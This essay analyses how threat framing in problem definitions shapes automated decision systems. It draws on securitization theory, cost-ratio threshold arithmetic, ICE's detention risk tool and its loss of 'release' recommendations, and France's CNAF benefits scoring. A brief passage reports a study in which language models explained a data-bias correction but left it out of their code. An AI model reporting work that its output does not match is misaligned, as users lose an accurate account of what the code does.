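# How threat framing in the problem definition shapes what deployed AI systems optimize

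## Securitization, and how a decision system is specified

Automated decision systems are computer programs that help an institution decide what to do about a person. Judges consult them before releasing a defendant, hospitals use them to pick patients for extra care, and welfare offices use them to choose which claims to investigate. Most use records about the person to predict some outcome, and the institution turns the prediction into a recommendation or an action. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), over 60% of the US population lives where courts use such tools before trial.

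Before anyone trains a model, somebody has to choose a frame, which is how the institution regards the people in its records. In a threat frame, they are possible dangers or cheats, and the main failure is to miss one. In a customer frame, the main failure is to lose a person's satisfaction, use or revenue. In a rights-holder frame, it is to wrongly deny, burden or overlook somebody with a claim. An institution may not write its frame down, but the frame still takes effect through the problem definition, the choices that turn a policy or business aim into a task that a program can perform and somebody can score.

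Well before AI decision systems spread, political scientists were studying how people come to count as threats. They call the process securitization, in which an issue becomes a security threat and the threat justifies exceptional measures. Most of their work concerns migration, disease and the environment, though some writers have applied the idea to the safety practices of AI companies. The theory has two main branches, which differ on whether someone must declare an issue a threat for it to become one.

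### The Copenhagen School: threats made by speech

The term "securitization" comes from Ole Wæver, a researcher at a peace research institute in Copenhagen. Baele and Thomson recount in *Securitization Theory* that he used a 1989 working paper to attack the common beliefs that threats exist before anyone talks about them and that more security is always better. He borrowed the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a speech act, an utterance that performs an action instead of describing it. A couple marry by saying "I do". On Wæver's account, a minister who calls migration a security threat likewise changes what the state may do about it.

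Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed this into a full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker, the "securitizing actor", declares that one thing threatens the survival of another. This is usually someone with authority, such as a minister or a general. Later writers call the threatening thing the "referent subject". The thing to be protected is the "referent object", and it must have a recognized claim to survive, such as a state, a nation, an industry or the climate. If an audience accepts the speaker's claim, the speaker gains room for exceptional measures that the ordinary rules would forbid. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, calls the attempt a "securitizing move" and distinguishes it from a successful securitization, which needs the audience's assent.

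In March 2002 a ship carrying 928 Iraqi Kurds landed in Sicily, and the Italian government declared a state of emergency. Boswell (2007), in *Migration Control in Europe After 9/11*, counts this among the clear examples of securitization in European politics. The government was the speaker, uncontrolled arrivals were the threat, the country's borders were the thing to be protected, and the state of emergency was the exceptional measure, but the audience is harder to identify.

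The theory applies to real threats as well as imaginary ones. Securitization theorists study what happens once people accept that an issue is a threat, and they mostly dislike the result, because an issue taken out of ordinary politics also escapes ordinary scrutiny. But the effects can be good as well as bad. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) discusses Stefan Elbe's finding that calling HIV/AIDS a security matter brought it attention and money. The label also risked handing the response to armies and intelligence services, and in poorer countries it could give soldiers priority for treatment, even though the disease was the same.

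The main criticism of the Copenhagen School concerns the audience. An issue counts as securitized only once the audience accepts the claim that it is a threat, yet the 1998 book barely explains who the audience is or how an observer would recognize acceptance. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka cite Paul Roe's study of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but won the vote in Parliament, so whether his move succeeded depends on which audience one counts. The theory also contains a basic tension, because it treats saying "security" as an act like saying "I do", which would mean the speaker alone creates the threat. Requiring the audience's agreement would instead make the threat the result of a negotiation that the speech only begins.

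For decision systems, the difficulty is more practical, because an analyst picks a cut-off score without giving a speech, and usually no audience hears about the choice.

### The Paris School: threats made by routine

Scholars around Didier Bigo, often called the Paris School, start from that sort of quiet work. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010), an essay co-written by Bigo, argues that police, border guards, intelligence officers and their contractors share habits, know-how and instruments, and that daily use of the instruments is enough to turn a group of people into something to watch. A database or a profiling form carries what the essay calls "a specific image of the threat" and an idea of what to do about it, so an officer who fills in the form need not hold any view about the people on it.

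Their best example, which involves no technology, is the "waiting zones" that French law provides for refugees and unwanted migrants at airports, ports and stations. A person in a zone stands on French soil but has not legally entered France, and so has weaker protection against detention and fewer rights of appeal. Even when officials take the person to a hospital, he or she legally remains in the zone. Parliament created the zones through ordinary legislation, without an emergency, yet the usual safeguards do not fully apply there.

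Databases can have a similar effect. Boswell describes Eurodac, a European Union database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, which governments built to establish which country had to handle a claim. After the attacks of September 2001 and the Madrid bombings of March 2004, ministers pressed for wider use of migration databases against terrorism, and in 2005 the European Commission called the security agencies' lack of access a serious gap. Under that proposal, fingerprints collected for asylum claims would also be used to find suspects. This could be proposed without persuading the public that asylum seekers were terrorists. Bigo, writing in the journal *Foucault Studies*, observes that suspicion of whole categories of people tends to end in "lists of persons of interest", and most risk scores produce a ranked list.

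Related work focuses on risk, where the Copenhagen School focused on emergency. Olaf Corry calls this "riskification", which covers measures against dangers that might take shape later. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, compares two such programmes in a chapter written with Augestad Knudsen. Assessors in Prevent, a British counterterrorism programme, look for traits defined in advance as signs of a risky person. EINSTEIN, an American system that monitored government networks for intrusions, came to flag unusual traffic. In both programmes, the tool helps determine what counts as a threat. Aanonsen also draws on Louise Amoore's point that pre-emption moves the burden of proof onto whoever argues against acting. This is persuasive, but the further conclusion that the production of insecurity has little to do with real or imagined risk seems too strong, because an intruder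 who steals files does damage regardless of which tool detects the theft.

The main objection to the Paris School is that it lacks a good theory of organizations. Boswell argues that it assumes agencies seek power and security professionals will take over any field they can. Immigration offices do not behave that way. They have to admit workers and tourists, deport some people, keep community relations calm and answer to courts. Because these goals conflict, the offices often prefer unclear policies that nobody can hold them to.

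Her evidence is that European governments largely declined to link migration control with terrorism after 2001, although they had a clear opportunity to do so. Most of the suspects held after the 2004 Madrid bombings were Moroccan, but the new Spanish government announced an amnesty that year and legalized more than 700,000 irregular migrants in early 2005, with Moroccans the largest group. In Britain, a 2001 law let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. A review committee then reported that nearly half the people of interest to the authorities were British nationals, and policy moved toward surveillance of suspects regardless of nationality.

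This is good evidence against the idea that a threat frame, once available, spreads by itself. It is weaker evidence about tools, because Boswell concedes that the databases were opened to counterterrorism and says only that the immigration agencies' own goals stayed the same. A person whose fingerprints are in the database may still be affected by the new use.

A threat frame in a decision system can therefore exist without securitization in the full Copenhagen sense. A welfare office that scores claims for fraud may act under ordinary law, without an emergency or a securitizing speech. Its scoring still relies on an answer to the theory's starting question of who threatens what. As the Paris School observed, an instrument can keep applying such an answer long after people have stopped asking the question.

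### From a purpose to a prediction task

Data scientists call the work of turning an aim into a task "problem formulation". In the classic study, published in 2019, Samir Passi and Solon Barocas followed a corporate data science team for eighteen months and watched it redefine its prediction task several times, as members learned which data they could get and which outcomes a model could predict. The final target was a negotiated translation of the business goal rather than something derived from it.

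Later interviews suggest that this is normal. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues asked fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare how they chose their target variables, the outcomes their models learn to predict. The interviewees mostly made do with the data at hand. They wanted a target that was valid, but also one that was simple, predictable, portable to other sites and needed few resources. When one candidate failed, they tried another. This process can favor a well-measured proxy over a poor measure of the intended outcome.

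Language models now take part in this work, with defaults of their own. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment, and tested whether the code accounted for the effect of past decisions on the recorded outcomes. With no hint in the prompt, none of the six older models did so for child welfare or healthcare. The five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. When the prompt stated the target, the key assumption and the procedure, the success rate was 99 to 100%. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses without a hint, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code didn't correct it.

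Zhang and Coston also cite a study by Herdağdelen and colleagues that randomly assigned preferences to AI agents working with expert analysts. The analysts followed their agent's preference in 86% of design choices and in 92% of choices about the outcome measure. If an office never discusses its target, then, the target may be whatever its AI assistant tends to write.

### Six places where a frame can enter

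Liu and colleagues describe such a system using X for what the institution knows about a person, Y for the outcome it cares about, and D for its decision, drawn from a set of allowable actions. The model estimates the risk R(X), the probability of Y given X, and the institution acts when R(X) is above a threshold t. If we include the records used to train the model and the tests used to evaluate it, a frame can affect six parts of the system: the target variable, the labels, the action set, the threshold, the metrics and the test scenarios.

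The target variable is the clearest of these. American health systems wanted to find the patients who most needed extra care, and widely used tools predicted future medical costs as a proxy for need. The scores predicted costs well, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The choice of target also determines whose conduct is in question. Liu and colleagues cite Meyer and others, who "flip the script" on criminal justice prediction by using the same methods that forecast a defendant's future crime to forecast harm done to the defendant, such as an unusually long sentence.

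Labels are the recorded answers a model learns from, and past decisions shape them. Suppose a child-welfare office investigates some calls and gives those families services. Fewer of them come back to its attention, so families who responded well to help look low-risk in the records, and a model trained on those records will tend to screen out similar families. The office wants to know the risk if it does nothing, E[Y(0) | X], but it has estimated the risk given its past decisions, E[Y | X]. One fix is to train only on calls that received no intervention. This works if chance more or less determined which families with similar records received an intervention, and if families of every kind sometimes went without one. Fraud records have a cruder version of the problem, because an office can confirm fraud only where it has investigated.

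The action set limits what a prediction can lead to. American courts use pretrial scores to decide on both detention and supervised release. In Cook County, supervised release means electronic monitoring, while a pilot in Queens offered counsellors and social services. People with the same score can therefore get an ankle monitor or a counsellor, depending on the options available to the court rather than on the model's accuracy.

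Thresholds often have no recorded origin. The Public Safety Assessment, a common American pretrial tool, comes with a widely copied matrix that turns scores into recommendations. Liu and colleagues could not establish how the matrix's thresholds were chosen.

An institution's metrics determine which failures it notices. In an outside evaluation, Epic's widely deployed sepsis warning system raised alerts on 18% of hospitalized patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Either figure alone would be misleading, and a hospital that counts only missed patients has a constant incentive to accept more alerts. Most systems are judged even more narrowly, by predictive accuracy, which does not measure whether anyone's health or schooling improved.

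Test scenarios are the cases that developers try before release. A team that tests a benefits system with forged payslips learns how many forgeries get through, but not how the system treats an honest cleaner whose hours change every week. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system produce harm, usually starts from an imagined adversary. It is a sound way to find weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, but a poor way to find out how a system treats people who are not attacking it.

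For a benefits office, the six choices might come out as follows.

| | Threat frame | Customer frame | Rights-holder frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target variable | Overpayment or fraud | Complaint or abandoned claim | Unpaid entitlement, wrongful refusal |
| Labels | Results of past investigations | Surveys, call records | Appeals won, arrears paid |
| Action set | Investigate, suspend, recover | Call back, simplify the form | Pay, correct, help to apply |
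| Threshold | Low, to miss few cheats | Set by the cost of contact | High for sanctions, low for help |
| Metrics | Fraud found, money recovered | Satisfaction, waiting time | Wrongful refusals, take-up |
| Test scenarios | Forged documents | Impatient user at a busy hour | Honest claimant with irregular income |

Real offices mix the columns. A frame is easier to see when most of the choices fall in one of them.

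### What an error costs

The threshold is the only entry point where the effect of a frame can be worked out by arithmetic. Let p be the probability that a claim is wrong. The office makes a wrongful flag, at cost C_FP, when it checks a correct claim, and has a missed case, at cost C_FN, when it leaves a wrong claim unchecked. Correct decisions have zero cost.

Checking a claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the check is a mistake only when the claim is good. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Checking is the cheaper choice when

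(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a designer would accept r wrongful flags to avoid one missed case, the cost ratio is r and the threshold is 1 / (1 + r). Equal costs give a threshold of 0.5, and a ratio of 20 gives 1/21, or about 0.048.

Now take an office with 10,000 claimants, 300 of whom it has wrongly paid. A model sorts them into three groups. Group A has 200 people at p = 0.6, which means 120 wrong payments. Group B has 1,000 people at p = 0.1, with 100 wrong payments. The remaining 8,800 people form group C, at about 0.009, with 80. Three rules for choosing whom to check give these results:

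| Rule | Check when p exceeds | Groups checked | Cases found | Wrongful flags | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat frame, cost ratio 20 | 0.048 | A and B | 220 | 980 | 80 |
| Rights-holder frame, equal costs | 0.5 | A | 120 | 80 | 180 |
| Revenue rule | 0.15 | A | 120 | 80 | 180 |

The revenue rule assumes that each wrong payment found brings back €1,000 and each check costs €150, so a check pays for itself when p is above 0.15. Even a correct check costs money here, but the formula still holds if the cost of a missed case is the €850 net recovery lost: 150 / (150 + 850) = 0.15. Checking group A nets €90,000. Adding group B would cost €150,000 and recover €100,000.

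The model, the data and the claimants are the same in every row. Raising the ratio from 1 to 20 catches 100 more cases and adds 900 wrongful flags, or nine for each extra case. A designer who would have accepted twenty could reasonably consider this a good trade. Twenty might be too low if a missed case meant a child in danger and a flag meant a short phone call. It looks very high if a missed case is an overpayment of €1,000 and a flag leads to a check that suspends a family's income. The rule doesn't determine which ratio is right, but someone has to choose a number to use it.

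Two of the rules pick the same people for different reasons. Any cost ratio between about 0.67 and 9 selects group A alone, and group C is selected only above 109, so an outsider who sees which groups are selected can infer only a range for the cost ratio. The result also depends on p being accurate. If past inspectors had exaggerated the problem in group B and its true rate were 0.04, the office should leave B alone even at a ratio of 20.

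A rights-holder frame may change what the system predicts as well as how errors are weighted. The office could decide that its worst failure is underpaying people, and predict underpayment instead of overpayment. The old score would then be of little use, since ranking people by likely overpayment does not show who is owed money. A wrongful flag would now mean an unnecessary letter offering a review, while a missed case would leave a family without money it is owed. A cost ratio of 20 would be reasonable here, and the office would contact many people on slight evidence. A low threshold therefore does not prove that a system has a threat frame. To identify the frame, one also has to know what the system predicts and what happens to the people it selects.

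### Law, budgets and data as a rival explanation

There is a serious case that framing has little effect on how a decision system is specified. On this view, an institution does what its statute requires with the staff and records it has, and talk of threats or customers doesn't change what it does.

Much of the evidence above supports it. Liu and colleagues argue that predicting medical costs was less a naive error than a natural result of how health systems generate data, because hospitals have to keep billing records to send bills. The data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed describe facing the same pressure. Legal requirements matter too. In 2013 the US housing department required cities to standardize how they assess homeless people for housing, and many adopted VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire they could download for free. Its developer later decided to phase it out, after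 evaluations found worse outcomes for some groups. The federal rule and the free download explain the questionnaire's spread about as well as any view of homeless people does.

A limited budget can erase the effect of a frame. If the benefits office has staff for only 200 checks, it will check group A under the threat frame, the rights-holder frame and the revenue rule, whatever the cost ratio.

The same example suggests how to tell the explanations apart. If the office had staff for 1,200 checks and budgets determined the outcome, it would work down the list into group B whatever its frame. If the frame mattered, an office that weighs the two errors equally would stop after group A and leave inspectors idle or give them other work. The data explanation can be tested in a similar way. If an office has good records of both underpayments and overpayments but predicts only overpayments, a lack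 of data doesn't explain its choice. To test the legal explanation, researchers can compare two offices that describe their claimants differently under the same statute, or one office before and after it changes its description under an unchanged statute. Experiments can go further and vary only the wording. Minutes and procurement papers help when they record why somebody rejected an alternative, since "we have no data on that" and "that is not our job" point to different causes.

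Clean comparisons of this kind will be rare, because governments tend to change the tool, the law and the budget together. New Jersey began using an algorithmic risk assessment before trial in 2017, and pretrial detention fell, but Liu and colleagues warn that such gains are hard to separate from wider reforms of prosecution. The explanations also influence one another. An office that has regarded claimants as likely cheats for twenty years will have hired investigators and kept careful records of fraud, and it may have asked parliament for stronger powers of recovery. A designer who arrives later and finds only fraud data is constrained by the data, but the earlier frame explains why the office collected those data. To credit the frame in such a case, one would need to show that it came first.

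## US immigration detention: a risk tool that stopped recommending release

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests somebody it wants to deport, it has to decide where that person will wait while an immigration court hears the case. Congress requires detention for some people, including those with certain convictions. For everyone else, ICE can keep the person in detention, offer release on a bond of at least $1,500, or release the person under supervision. Regulations require ICE to decide case by case, based on whether the person is dangerous or likely to flee.

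From January 2013, officers across the country had to run a program called the Risk Classification Assessment before making this decision. It covered between 350,000 and 450,000 people a year. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, published the program's scoring rules for the first time. They requested the rules in 2014, but the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, replied that it had no such records. They sued, reached a settlement in January 2017 and eventually received more than 1,700 pages.

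The tool's stated purpose was to limit detention. Dora Schriro reviewed the immigration detention system for the department in 2009, when critics inside and outside government complained that it had become indistinguishable from prison. Officials promised that a standard assessment would reserve detention for people who posed a real risk and spare those whom detention would harm most, such as pregnant women and the seriously ill. ICE also had a financial motive. Koulish (2018), in *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era*, quotes a budget request in which the agency planned to "focus costly detention space on criminal and priority aliens".

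The designers therefore considered two possible failures from the start, releasing a dangerous person and locking up a harmless one. But the UN refugee agency reviewed an early version of the tool and thought its method was "heavily weighted in favour of detention".

### How the tool turned a record into a recommendation

An officer first checked for a "special vulnerability", such as a disability or sole care of a child. The program checked whether the law required detention, then calculated two scores.

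The danger score came mostly from criminal records. In the first version, the charge behind the arrest added 2 points if ICE classed it as low severity, 4 if moderate, 6 if high and 7 if highest. Earlier convictions added fewer points as they aged. ICE classed drunk driving and domestic violence as low severity, but a charge for either, even without a conviction, added 7 points, as many as kidnapping. A suspected gang tie also added 7. A total of 0 to 4 meant low danger, 5 to 11 medium, and 12 or more high.

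The flight score added points for some factors and subtracted them for others. A final deportation order with no appeal pending added 5 points, and having no stable address added 2. Having a citizen spouse or child subtracted 2, and living with close family, having a lawyer or holding a work permit each subtracted 1. A total of −5 or below counted as low flight risk, and +2 or above counted as high.

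The program combined the two levels into one of four results: release, detention with a bond, detention without a bond, or "supervisor to determine", which is not a recommendation. The table gives the results for people whom the law did not require ICE to detain. It omits the separate rules for vulnerable people and those with deportation orders.

| Danger / flight risk | 2012 | January 2014 | February 2015 |
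|---|---|---|---|
| Low / low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low / medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
| Low / high | Bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium / low | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium / medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | No bond |
| Medium / high | Bond | Bond | No bond |
| High / low | Bond | Bond | No bond |
| High / medium | Bond | No bond | No bond |
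| High / high | Bond | No bond | No bond |

Even at the start, the tool rarely recommended release. Within about a month of the national launch, it was recommending release in 0.8% of cases, bond in 33% and detention without bond in 47%, and leaving 20% to a supervisor. ICE staff released 10%, more than the tool recommended, but they also detained far more without bond (76%) and set a bond for 15%. The law is part of the explanation. *ICE's Computerized Detention Decision-Maker Can't Work Because of Mandatory Detention Laws* (2015), a note from the American Immigration Council, an advocacy group, reports that ICE detained 80% of the people it arrested in fiscal year 2013.

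### The 2014 and 2015 versions

In January 2014 ICE raised domestic violence and most drug possession from low to moderate severity, and lowered petty theft and illegal re-entry to low. It also lowered the maximum score for low danger from 4 points to 3 and the minimum score for high danger from 12 to 9. For flight risk, it gave more weight to family ties and a settled address and made the low level easier to reach. The new version was harsher toward people with criminal records and more lenient toward settled families without them. It recommended release for two combinations of risk levels, up from one.

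The changes to offence scores and thresholds reinforced each other. Suppose ICE arrests a man with one recent conviction for possessing cocaine. He has a work permit, valid identification and a citizen child, and has lived with his family at the same address for a year. In 2012 the conviction was worth 2 points and his flight score was −5, even with a point added for drug use, so the tool recommended release. In 2014 the conviction was worth 4 points and the ceiling for low danger was lower. Either change alone would have left him a low danger, but together they made him a medium danger and sent his case to a supervisor.

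The February 2015 version followed a new enforcement policy from President Obama, which made recent arrivals a priority for deportation. Entering the country without authorization after January 1, 2014 now added 14 points to the flight score. High risk began at 9, and a person's ties could subtract at most 6 points in total, so a recent arrival with every possible tie still scored 8, a medium risk. ICE also stopped counting earlier attempts to abscond and pending appeals, and removed bond from the list of recommendations. The new version was more lenient about ordinary traffic offences, which no longer counted toward danger.

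Evans and Koulish conclude that the tool had stopped measuring risk and begun measuring enforcement priority, although what it measured was still called risk. This seems right for the flight score, because a tool meant to predict who will abscond has little reason to ignore whether someone has absconded before.

Evans and Koulish's argument about the danger score is less convincing. The tool also recommended how secure detained people's housing should be, and the designers left the extra points for drunk driving and domestic violence out of that calculation. Evans and Koulish infer from this that the designers knew the points didn't reflect danger. But a man who drives drunk can be a serious danger on the road but not in a dormitory, so there was a reasonable case for scoring him differently for the two decisions.

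### Agreement with officers as the metric

An officer could disagree with the tool's recommendation, and a supervisor made the final decision. In February 2013, supervisors overrode the tool in 25% of cases, and ICE treated this rate as a problem to fix.

Some of the overrides resulted from an ordinary defect in the tool. The most common reason for an override was expedited removal, a fast-track deportation procedure that requires detention. The tool recommended bond in those cases, supervisors corrected it, and ICE changed the rule within months.

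The next most common cause of overrides was drunk driving. In about 30% of cases involving such a charge or conviction, supervisors refused the bond that the tool had recommended. Some field offices never offered bond to these people, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. ICE planned to change the scores if necessary, rather than tell the offices to follow the tool or ask which of them was right. Headquarters told field offices that the January 2014 revision would "strengthen alignment both with ICE priorities and with the actual Detain/Release decisions", and that it expected fewer overrides as a result.

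Agreement with officers is a poor test of how well the tool predicts whether a released person will come to court or commit a crime. Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the weights and received none. They also found no sign that ICE had adjusted the scores based on what released people went on to do. There is still a reasonable case for changing the tool when officers disagree with it. It ignored things an officer might know, including threats to national security and conditions in a person's home country, so persistent disagreement could reveal a real gap. Officers also tend to work around a tool they think is wrong.

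ICE could also reduce overrides without resolving any disagreement. When the tool returned "supervisor to determine", the supervisor had nothing to override and didn't have to write down a reason. In 2014 ICE moved people with low danger and high flight risk into that category.

*The Human Factor* (Koulish 2019), a working paper on 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, similarly concludes that officers' preferences explain changes to the tool. If so, the officers it was meant to restrain were partly shaping it. A strict office would override the tool's recommendations, headquarters would adjust the scores to reduce overrides, and the stricter scores would then apply in every office.

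### June 2017: release disappears

On June 5, 2017, ICE removed "release" from the actions the tool could recommend. Reporters made the change public a year later. In a statement carried by Defense One (2018), the Department of Homeland Security said it made the change to "better align" ICE's processes with President Trump's executive order on border security, apparently with Section 6, which deals with detention. The department cited policy and did not claim that people rated low risk had turned out to be dangerous.

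An administration is entitled to pursue more detention within the law, and a tool that kept recommending release would have conflicted with its instructions to staff. But the regulations require individual decisions, and after the change the tool could not recommend release for anyone, however low their score.

Because the change was abrupt, David Hausman, who had worked on ICE data as a civil liberties lawyer, could measure its effect. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions made just before and just after June 5, a method called regression discontinuity in time. Arrest patterns and officers' attitudes usually drift over weeks or months, so if release rates change sharply on the day of a software update, and nothing else changed that day, the update is the likely cause.

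The share of people whom ICE released, with or without a bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

Human review offset little of the change. Officers rejected the new recommendations only slightly more often than before. Hausman found that supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice, which reinforced the change.

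Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's release recommendations and almost none of its detention recommendations. By contrast, in one study that Hausman cites, judges in criminal bail cases overrode 12% of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. Hausman suggests that ICE officers follow the tool more closely than judges do because officers answer to supervisors, while judges are independent.

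Because officers had so often ignored "release", removing it may not explain most of the fall. The same update cut referrals to a supervisor by two thirds and changed the flight scores. Cases that would once have gone to "supervisor to determine" could now be marked "detain", a recommendation that staff almost never rejected. This may have mattered more than removing "release". Hausman cannot separate the effects of the new scores from those of the new recommendations. His data also lack demographic details, so he cannot tell whether the change affected some nationalities more than others.

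Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, add that officers in New York began rejecting the tool's advice in February 2017, four months before the update. A gradual shift like this would not produce a jump on one day in June, so it doesn't undermine Hausman's estimate, but it does suggest that ICE was again adapting the tool to what its officers were already doing.

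### Low-risk people in New York

The NYCLU, a civil liberties group in New York, asked ICE for its local records in July 2018 and sued for them that December. In *Declaration of David Hausman*, Hausman (2020) analysed the records for a later lawsuit. These are his counts for people whom the tool rated as both a low danger and a low flight risk. They apparently include some people whom the law required ICE to detain.

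| Year | People rated low risk | Tool recommended release | Released | Bond set | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 62 | 23 | 66 (44%) |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 179 | 36 | 116 (35%) |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 29 | 1 | 94 (76%) |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 | 0 | 66 (58%) |
| 2017 | 244 | 148 | 33 | 3 | 208 (85%) |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 158 (97%) |
| 2019, to September | 70 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 67 (96%) |

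Before the June 2017 change, the tool recommended release for 69% of this group and ICE detained 53% of them without bond. Afterwards it recommended release for none, and ICE detained 96%.

Hausman told the court that the change in recommendations had caused the change in decisions. The table only partly supports this claim. New York's officers had already more than doubled their detention of low-risk people between 2014 and 2015, while the tool was still recommending release for most of them.

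The removal of bond fits Hausman's account better. Among people of all risk levels, the New York office set 559 bonds in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016, and the tool last recommended a bond there on February 13, 2015. The new enforcement priorities probably also changed whom ICE arrested, so the software may not explain the whole decline. ICE has disputed that the option was gone, stating in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* that the tool "can still make recommendations on bond eligibility", but Hausman found no such recommendations in the 11,185 New York cases after February 13, 2015.

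In 2018 the tool recommended detention for 19 of the 163 low-risk people in New York and left the other 144 to a supervisor. ICE released only five of the 163 and set no bonds, so supervisors must have detained at least 139 people about whom the tool had made no recommendation. This matters for assigning responsibility, because ICE could not say that its staff were following the computer in these cases. News reports often said that the tool always recommended detention after 2017, which was wrong for this group. The Intercept reported that the tool's recommendations to detain low-risk people had risen from 53% to 97%, but those figures describe ICE's final decisions.

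### The lawsuit

In February 2020 the NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a public defender organization, filed a class action accusing ICE's New York office of a "No-Release Policy". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, ICE mainly argued that no such policy existed and that officers were using their discretion in every case. Its lawyers accepted that a blanket policy would violate immigration law, at least without a formal rulemaking. Judge Alvin Hellerstein, relying partly on the detention figures, found that the plaintiffs could probably prove the policy existed. On March 31 he ordered the office to return to individual assessments.

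In a 2022 settlement, ICE agreed to consider release in each case and to look for special vulnerabilities. Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reported that ICE also agreed to consider how much a person could afford to pay.

The settlement seems to have had little effect on detention. Between March 2022 and February 2025, the New York office released 0.8% of people in its cases and set a bond for another 0.4%, according to Newsday. From 2013 to mid-2017, the figures had been about 16% and 13%. In 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the agreement and ordered it to write a compliance plan. He also extended the court's monitoring by a day for each day ICE failed to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

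Most of that period fell under President Biden, so Trump's executive order cannot be the whole explanation. The statute governing people whom ICE may release had not changed. The local practice continued under a new president and after an injunction and a settlement, which looks more like the routines that the Paris School describes than like obedience to one order. Its persistence also suggests that restoring "release" to the software would not have been enough to end the practice in New York.

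### What people still decided, and the tool in 2025 and 2026

People kept formal control throughout these changes. Officers interviewed each person and entered much of the information about flight risk, and supervisors could release anyone whom the law did not require ICE to detain. Detained people could also ask an immigration judge for a bond. According to the 2020 lawsuit, judges in New York granted one to about 40% of the people they saw, though getting a hearing could take weeks or months. Neither the judge nor the detained person saw the tool's risk ratings, so neither could cite ICE's own finding of low risk.

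Officers still released people against the tool's advice. HSToday summarizes an audit by the department's inspector general that identified 11,754 such releases. In a sample of 266, officers and supervisors had not adequately justified 190. The auditors also found that the office overseeing the tool had disbanded in January 2017 and that ICE had not given the job to anyone else. The auditors had good reason to want written explanations, but since 2017 the duty to explain has applied mainly to releases, because the tool never recommends release and officers therefore have no such recommendation to reject.

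The tool's current role is harder to establish. ICE was still using risk classifications in March 2026, when its court filing about the detention centre in Dilley, Texas, described a separate area for women with no criminal record and "low-risk classification levels" (ICE, 2026). The filing doesn't name the Risk Classification Assessment, although recommending a security level was one of the tool's functions. It is also not publicly clear whether ICE has restored "release" or "bond" as a recommendation.

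A legal change may have reduced the tool's role. In July 2025 ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, instructed staff to deny bond hearings to people who had ever entered the country between official crossings, and to hold them until their cases ended. More than 300 judges had rejected this policy by February 2026, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Jayapal (2026), but the administration was still relying on it. If staff apply the instruction, a low risk score cannot lead to release for anyone it covers, because ICE reads the law as requiring their detention whatever the score. Some detentions seem to have involved no assessment at all. In July 2025 the Southern District of New York (2025) agreed with a woman who argued that ICE had jailed her without any individual finding that she was dangerous or likely to flee.

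### What the rules showed in advance

People inside the department could see each change in the scoring rules before it affected anyone, but outsiders had no access to the rules until Evans and Koulish put the files online in 2020. Headquarters emailed field offices about the 2014 revision on January 6, and the new versions went live starting January 11. Headquarters announced the 2015 revision on February 11, two days before the last bond recommendation in New York.

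A reader of the 2012 rules could have worked out that few people would qualify for release. Someone with no criminal record who lived with a citizen spouse and had valid identification scored −4, which was still a medium flight risk, and the case went to a supervisor. Under the January 2014 rules, one drug conviction ruled out a release recommendation, and ICE wrote in the accompanying memo that it expected fewer overrides. In February 2015, a reader could have subtracted 6 from 14 to find that no recent arrival could be a low flight risk, and could have seen that bond was no longer a possible result. In June 2017, "release" was also missing from the list of possible results.

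A reader could not have predicted from the rules how staff would respond. Release rates fell by half in June 2017, and supervisors started overruling the officers who still released people. In 2015, under the rules, the tool still recommended release for 79 of the 124 low-risk people in New York, and ICE released 29.

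## French family benefits: a score trained to find overpayments

The changes to ICE's tool are clearest in the list of actions it could recommend. In France, a dispute over family benefits concerns an earlier design choice, the target variable. The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) is the national fund that heads a network of local offices paying benefits to 13.8 million households a month. These include child benefit, housing aid, a minimum income called RSA and the *prime d'activité*, a top-up for people on low wages.

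Most of these amounts depend on what households declare about their income, work and living arrangements. The rules are complicated, and people make mistakes that lead the offices to pay too much or too little. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the fund's public account of its current model, reports that checks of all kinds corrected €1.68 billion of errors in 2024. About a quarter of that, some €420 million, was money the offices owed to families. CNAF gives every household a monthly score that estimates only the risk of an overpayment, and the offices use it to help choose whom to check.

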